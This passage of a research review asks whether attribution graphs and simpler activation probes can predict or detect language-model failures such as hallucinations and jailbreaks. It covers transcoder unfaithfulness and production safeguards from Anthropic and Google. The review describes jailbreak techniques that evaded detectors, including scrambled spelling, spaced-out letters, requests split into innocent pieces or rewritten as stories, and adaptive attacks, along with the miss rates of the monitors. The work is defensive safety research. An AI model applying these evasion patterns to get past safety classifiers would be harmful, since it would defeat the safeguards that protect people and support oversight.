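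For the question about the war, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, and interventions on those features supported this explanation. When the researchers tried to trace where the features came from, error nodes hid part of the path.

Another result is more encouraging for prediction, because the same heads played a similar role on two very different prompts. When Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads responded to a match between the fruit and the colour, and another set responded to a mismatch. These heads also helped separate the correct "18+5=23" from the incorrect "18+6=23". The paper doesn't present this as a forecast, however.

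Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear and the results may apply even more narrowly to one prompt. They also have to look for important inhibition by hand. Their examples cover repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and simple true-or-false judgements. Nobody appears to have published a new trace of the jailbreak or the Karpathy error using their method.

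### Error nodes hide most on unusual prompts

Haiku's transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the error can be much larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled letters and irregular capitals. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

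Transcoders learn from typical text, so an attribution graph is likely to explain least on unusual prompts. This is a serious weakness for forecasting jailbreaks, because many of them disguise a request with strange spelling or formatting. For example, the graph explained little when a question about a "bomb" was written with spaces between the letters of that word.

A prompt can be very hard to trace without being a successful jailbreak, as when Haiku refused the scrambled request. A developer who treated a large share of error nodes as a warning in itself could therefore get false alarms.

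Error nodes were also a common obstacle for Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who tried to improve the transcoders of a small model, GPT-2, by training them to match its final output as well as each layer's. The replacement model then imitated GPT-2 better, and the mismatch between their outputs fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure. But it didn't explain any more of the computation, since the share of influence that passed through features rather than error nodes fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

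### The right output by the wrong route

A replacement model can also produce the right output by a different method from the original, a problem known as mechanistic unfaithfulness. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated it on a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. The network handles every number separately:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

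ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Olah trained a transcoder on this network using random lists, but made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear about 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole list. Activating one feature instead of three reduced its training penalty, but the network itself processes this list like any other.

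Someone relying on the transcoder would expect a change to the first number to affect the outputs for the second and third. In the real network, that change affects only the output for the first. An unfaithful graph could mislead a forecaster in the same way, by matching the model on the original input but going wrong when the input changes.

Olah, who works at Anthropic, also tried a remedy: training the transcoder to match both the network's output and how that output responds to small changes in the input. This removed the false feature but slightly distorted some of the others. He describes the note as very preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs these responses.

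### Can cross-layer transcoders skip a step?

Haiku's graphs use cross-layer transcoders, and an independent project found that these have an additional weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a write-up of a one-week research sprint that became an ICML 2026 paper, used a two-layer network built by hand to calculate

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

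Consider a network whose first layer calculates two XORs, each true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and whose second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the network's outputs perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs straight to the answer. A graph built from this transcoder would imply that blocking the signal between the layers makes no difference, but blocking it breaks the real network. Single-layer transcoders found both steps.

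The researchers blame the way training penalises large outputs. If a feature writes with strength $w$ to each of $N$ layers, the penalty depends on the combined length of those outputs:

$$\sqrt{w^2 + w^2 + \dots + w^2} = \sqrt{N}\,w$$

Writing to nine layers therefore counts as $3w$, while nine separate features would count as $9w$ in total. The sparsity penalty is lower when an early feature writes directly to later layers than when the transcoder represents the steps in between.

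This is harder to show in language models, because nobody knows their true mechanisms. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, an imbalance not found in single-layer transcoders. The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence from a common software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer version suggested that the model had simply memorised the text, and the single-layer version that it also used general features for lists of present-tense verbs.

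These accounts lead to different forecasts, because general verb features should also matter in a licence the model has never seen. When the researchers altered the verb features on a licence they had invented, the model switched from forms like "publish" to forms like "publishing". This is good evidence that the features exist and affect the output. But the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account of the original licence may still be correct, and one reader objected that the transcoder might just have missed a feature in this case.

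Another reader said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than the two used in training. That test is close to what a forecaster needs. The researchers called it an interesting idea but didn't report a result. Their preferred fix is to penalise the outputs to each layer separately, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

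The interventions on Haiku show that the traced features can affect the real model's replies, but not that the graph includes every step between those features and the reply. If a step is missing, a small rewording of the prompt could disrupt it and change the reply, with no sign of this in the graph.

### Matching outputs is not enough

Agreement between the replacement model and the original is a poor test for this problem, since the toy transcoder agreed with its network on every input and still had the wrong circuit. Agreement also varies widely with the prompts. The rate was only about half for Anthropic's research model, but *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a small model on prompts about how AI agents use memory. The paper argues that this rules out a poor transcoder as the reason it found no circuit for one task, but the toy example shows that high agreement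 isn't enough to rule that out.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which disturbing the replacement model should have the same effect as disturbing the original. Ameisen and colleagues had tested this on their own models and found that, one layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences then grew with each layer, and the sizes of the changes differed more when the transcoder was larger. Larger transcoders may therefore reduce the error nodes without making long-range predictions more reliable.

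### Replication and automatic labelling

Other groups have reproduced many of the original findings. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe several independent versions of the method, and by August 2025 people had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website. In Gemma 2 2B, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas again activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that track where a clause ends, and altering those features changed how the model continued an ambiguous sentence.

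This replication makes it unlikely that the method works only when Anthropic uses it. But the models were much smaller than Haiku, and the behaviours the team describes were mostly simple, such as recalling facts, finding antonyms and comparing numbers. The replication therefore adds little evidence about refusals or invented answers.

Automatic labelling could remove another obstacle, the hours that people spend reading each graph. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) presents a program that measures each feature's activity on a few related prompts and labels the feature by the words on which it is most active. The program then groups features that have the same label and a similar role. Processing one prompt took 14 to 24 minutes on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take 10 to 17 days, or less with more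 processors.

To test the labels, researchers suppressed the features for one item in Gemma 2 2B and boosted those for another, then checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, they replaced the features for Indiana with those for Minnesota to see whether the model would name Saint Paul.

| Question | Swaps tried | Swaps that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% |
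| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% |

For state capitals, random features from the same layers worked only 0.7% of the time. In a smaller comparison, features chosen using people's labels changed the answer to Austin for 38 of 49 states, compared with 40 for features chosen using automatic labels. The labels therefore identify features that affect the answer, at least for some kinds of question.

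The figures don't show that anyone could have predicted which swaps would work. For each pair of items, Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of features and, where the default strength failed, searched for a strength that worked. They also tested only two-step factual questions. ADAG, which automated similar work for the medication jailbreak, gave one influential group of neurons a misleading label, so automatic labels may be less reliable for refusals.

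### Use on newer Anthropic models

Anthropic continues to use attribution graphs on its commercial models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku, lists them among the methods used in the alignment assessment before release. The card describes these methods as "tools to assess and understand specific model behaviors", which means they are used to explain behavior. Its abstract and introduction mention no failure that a graph predicted before anyone saw it.

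No other published work appears to report such a forecast. The closest examples are small rewordings of prompts that researchers had already studied, such as the question about detecting a bomb with the letters of "bomb" spaced out.

Lindsey and colleagues treat graphs as a source of hypotheses and say there is a very significant chance that the graphs miss computation that matters for safety. If their method found no problem in a model, they would treat this as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

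A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and that graphs would reveal it a quarter of the time. If they reveal nothing, the chance that it is there anyway is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80} \approx 0.16$$

The search has lowered the risk only from 20% to about 16%, even assuming that graphs never raise a false alarm.

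Lindsey and colleagues argue that graphs are still worth using because finding the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. Researchers can test for a suspected mechanism with simpler tools such as probes, but they have to think of it first, which will probably get harder as models become more complex. Lindsey and colleagues say they found mechanisms with their graphs that they would not have guessed, although they didn't record their guesses beforehand. They also say that when the method works, an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours.

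This is a good argument for graphs as a research tool, and the spaced-out "bomb" example supports it. The argument is weaker for the two main failures, because Qi et al. and Ferrando et al. had already explained important parts of both without attribution graphs.

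## Do simpler detectors predict these failures as well?

A developer who only wants a warning doesn't need to know how a failure happens. A probe can learn to recognise failures from labelled examples, and it adds almost no computation to running the model, so probes are the obvious baseline for attribution graphs. The graph classifier CRV detected reasoning errors better than probes did, but no published study appears to have compared graphs with probes on invented facts or jailbreaks. Probes have been tested far more widely than graphs on those failures, and companies already use probes to protect commercial models.

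### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations in long answers (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*). They collected answers to thousands of questions about general topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates and citations in each answer, searched the web for them and labelled each one as supported or not. Items with too little evidence either way counted as invented.

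The labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered items.

The probe gives each token $i$ a score between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^{T} h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations at a late layer, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An item's score is the highest score among its tokens. A second version of the probe also uses adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights inserted into the model. These improve detection but can change the model's answers.

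The main rival method was semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers disagree in meaning when it answers the same question several times. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample some answers, group those that imply each other, and calculate how spread out the groups are. *HalluScan* (2026) gives a simple version based on counts. If $K$ answers fall into $M$ groups, and group $k$ contains $|C_k|$ of them, then

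$$p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose a model answers five times when asked to name a paper by some researcher.

| Answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All name the same paper, in different words | 5 | 0 |
| Three name one paper, the others name two more | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| All name different papers | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

High entropy suggests the model is guessing. But if Haiku named the ImageNet paper every time someone asked about Karpathy, the entropy would be zero and the answer would still be wrong. The agreement check that Cheang and colleagues tried had the same weakness.

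The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The medical and maths questions came from collections that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

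The comparison on long answers is a little unfair to semantic entropy, which other researchers designed for short ones. The linear probe also lost its lead in some tests on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On trivia, for example, it scored 0.92, while a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token scored 0.94. Still, the transfer to maths is impressive, because a wrong solution usually contains no invented name.

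These scores aren't yet reliable enough for a product. In long factual answers, the best probe caught 72% of invented items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones. The researchers also tried making the model stop and decline whenever a token's score was too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Because the probe scores a name as the model writes it, it detects an invention in progress but can't forecast which questions will produce one.

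### What the known-entity features contributed

Three of the researchers, Obeso, Ferrando and Neel Nanda, had also worked on *Do I Know This Entity?*, which found the features in Gemma for familiar and unfamiliar names. If knowing about those features helps people build a hallucination detector, we would expect it to have helped in this work.

The paper cites the known-entity features, along with the similar ones in Haiku, as related work, but the probe doesn't use them. It learned its direction from the labels, so someone who had never heard of these features could have trained it the same way. The earlier discovery may have made the team more confident that the activations held a usable signal, although other groups had already trained hallucination probes.

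The probes also worked on text that a different model had written, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. A probe used this way has no access to the writer, so it can't be detecting whether the writer's "can't answer" features were active. It might be detecting whether the reading model recognizes the names. That would fit the finding that text from larger models was harder to check, since it may contain true facts that the reading model hasn't learned. Comparing the probe's direction with the known-entity features would help settle this.

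The Karpathy error is difficult for this kind of detector because Karpathy and the ImageNet paper are both real, and only the link between them is false. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many factual errors have no single invented item to flag. Their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase in such cases, so the probe may catch some of them.

### Readable features against plain probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly tested whether interpretable features make better jailbreak detectors. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Some classifiers used sparse autoencoder features, and others were linear probes on the raw activations. The team expected the feature-based classifiers to do better on unfamiliar data, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn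 accidental patterns.

The training data included harmful requests wrapped in four jailbreaks, and harmful-looking text with a harmless instruction, such as counting its words. The hardest test drew on other collections of prompts and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions. The plain probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999. The best single feature did clearly worse. Combinations of features nearly matched the plain probe on familiar data but fell behind on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

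This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. A plain probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar data than one trained on the activations themselves. The same kind of loss produces error nodes in an attribution graph. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that classifiers using autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple alternatives.

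Neither study tested the connections between features, which are what a graph adds. The Google DeepMind task was also easier than forecasting a jailbreak, because a request counted as harmful whether or not the model would have complied. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained had to predict which attempts would succeed, and they did poorly on new methods of attack. Detecting harmful requests is often enough for someone who wants to block attacks.

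### Probes in commercial safeguards

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors Claude's activations in every exchange. If its score is high enough, a second classifier, made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

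$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The false refusal rate was therefore at most 0.05%, and could be lower if some of the flagged requests were harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation. The first generation of these classifiers added 23.7% and also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

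The next table compares the new system with two designs without a probe. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
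| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The third column shows how often paid testers found a way through, which doesn't measure what share of real attacks the system blocks. Its last figure also comes from a single jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, we would expect 3.7 in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The saving in cost is clear, but the gain in security over the first system is less certain. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

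Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google, too, now runs in Gemini. The table shows the percentage of attacks missed by a simple probe that averages its score over all tokens, the probe the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to judge each prompt.

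| Type of attack | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. Using Flash for the 8% of prompts where the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

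Newer models use similar designs. The security company NeuralTrust reports that a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. Developers can partly choose how often such systems refuse harmless requests. Anthropic set Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block more harmless requests than before so that they would be more likely to stop dangerous ones.

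### High scores and missed attacks

Results from open models are less encouraging. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on four models and 12 families of jailbreak. The linear probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.95 across the models. But when its threshold was set to flag about 1% of real users' harmless prompts, it caught only 19% to 42% of the attacks. With a 5% limit, it caught 40% to 71%.

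The threshold was hard to set. The researchers chose it to flag 5% of a clean set of harmless instructions, but the probe then flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users. The probe was trained on only 1,600 prompts and had no second classifier behind it, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic's or Google's systems can do. Its results still show, as CRV's false alarms did, that a high AUROC is not enough to make a detector reliable.

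Attackers can also adapt to a probe. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes one that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of 300 requests reworked by an adaptive attack. Reading the model's internal activations evidently did not protect this probe, although Anthropic argues that attackers will find activations much harder to manipulate than output. The probe also separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.79, so it had partly learned differences unrelated to harm.

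### Does knowing the mechanism help to repair a detector?

A probe can warn that a failure is likely without explaining why. People who study mechanisms argue that an explanation can help them find failures, decide what to repair and predict when a probe will stop working. There are a few cases of this, but most involve understanding the detector or its training data rather than the language model.

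In the Google DeepMind comparison, readable features helped improve the plain probe that later outperformed them. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because only their harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences from the data, which also helped the plain probe, since it would presumably have learned the same false cues. The readable features may not have been necessary, however, because Kantamneni and colleagues could find such cues with simpler methods.

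The averaging probe's failure on long prompts has a simple explanation too. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each score 4 and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the average is

$$\frac{20 \times 4 - 30}{50} = 1$$

In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it is

$$\frac{20 \times 4 - 9{,}980}{10{,}000} = -0.99$$

In a long prompt, the rest of the text can outweigh a short harmful passage in a probe's score. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected avoids this by computing weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and using the highest one. It caught 97% of the attacks in very long prompts, although its training data contained only short prompts. Understanding how the probe works was enough to fix it, and nobody had to trace anything inside Gemini.

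Tehabsim and colleagues went further and traced how a more complicated detector, MTK, arrives at its scores. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of harmful and harmless reference prompts. At each layer, it finds the $k$ nearest harmless references and counts how many harmful references are closer than each of them. If $m_j$ is that count for the $j$-th nearest harmless reference, the layer's value is

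$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

A prompt that resembles the harmful references gets a high value, and MTK flags prompts whose values across the layers look unusual. On Llama 3, it usually ranked attacks from the SAA family above harmless prompts (AUROC 0.918), but it caught only 0.2% of these attacks when false alarms were limited to 5%. The trace showed that on three of the four models, including Llama 3, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references nearby than ordinary prompts did, so MTK was responding to how unusual a prompt was rather than how harmful it was.

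Because the scores depend on the reference prompts, the researchers replaced 200 of the harmful ones with prompts shaped like SAA attacks. Detection of SAA on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 44% to 32% and detection of the other families from 47% to 10%. The trace explained why the detector missed SAA, but that didn't guarantee that a repair would work on another model. Even without the trace, a developer might have tried adding examples of the missed attack.

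Better training examples alone can greatly reduce a probe's false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A standard probe flagged 98% of harmless look-alikes. After training with matched harmless examples, a probe flagged a median of 11% in applications it had seen in training. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) improved probes on unfamiliar data by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input.

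The Haiku jailbreak trace does suggest one useful change to a safeguard. Haiku put the hidden request together only in its reply, so a classifier should have a better chance of recognising such a request if it reads the prompt and reply together. Cunningham and colleagues made this change after finding that attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and that these attacks often became detectable once the model started to answer. With one classifier reading both sides, testers found 2 serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 before. The counts are small, but the rate fell, as we would expect from the trace. The researchers say they discovered the weakness through adversarial testing, so the trace is consistent with the change but doesn't seem to have led to it.

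For hallucinations, knowing how the model produces an error does help explain when a probe will miss it. Cheang and colleagues' experiments, which didn't use attribution graphs, suggest that probes miss errors based on real associations because the model produces those errors much as it produces correct answers. If the same is true of chat models, the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained should miss more false claims about well-known people than about obscure ones. Researchers could check this by calculating the AUROC separately for familiar and unfamiliar names, using answers the probes have already scored.
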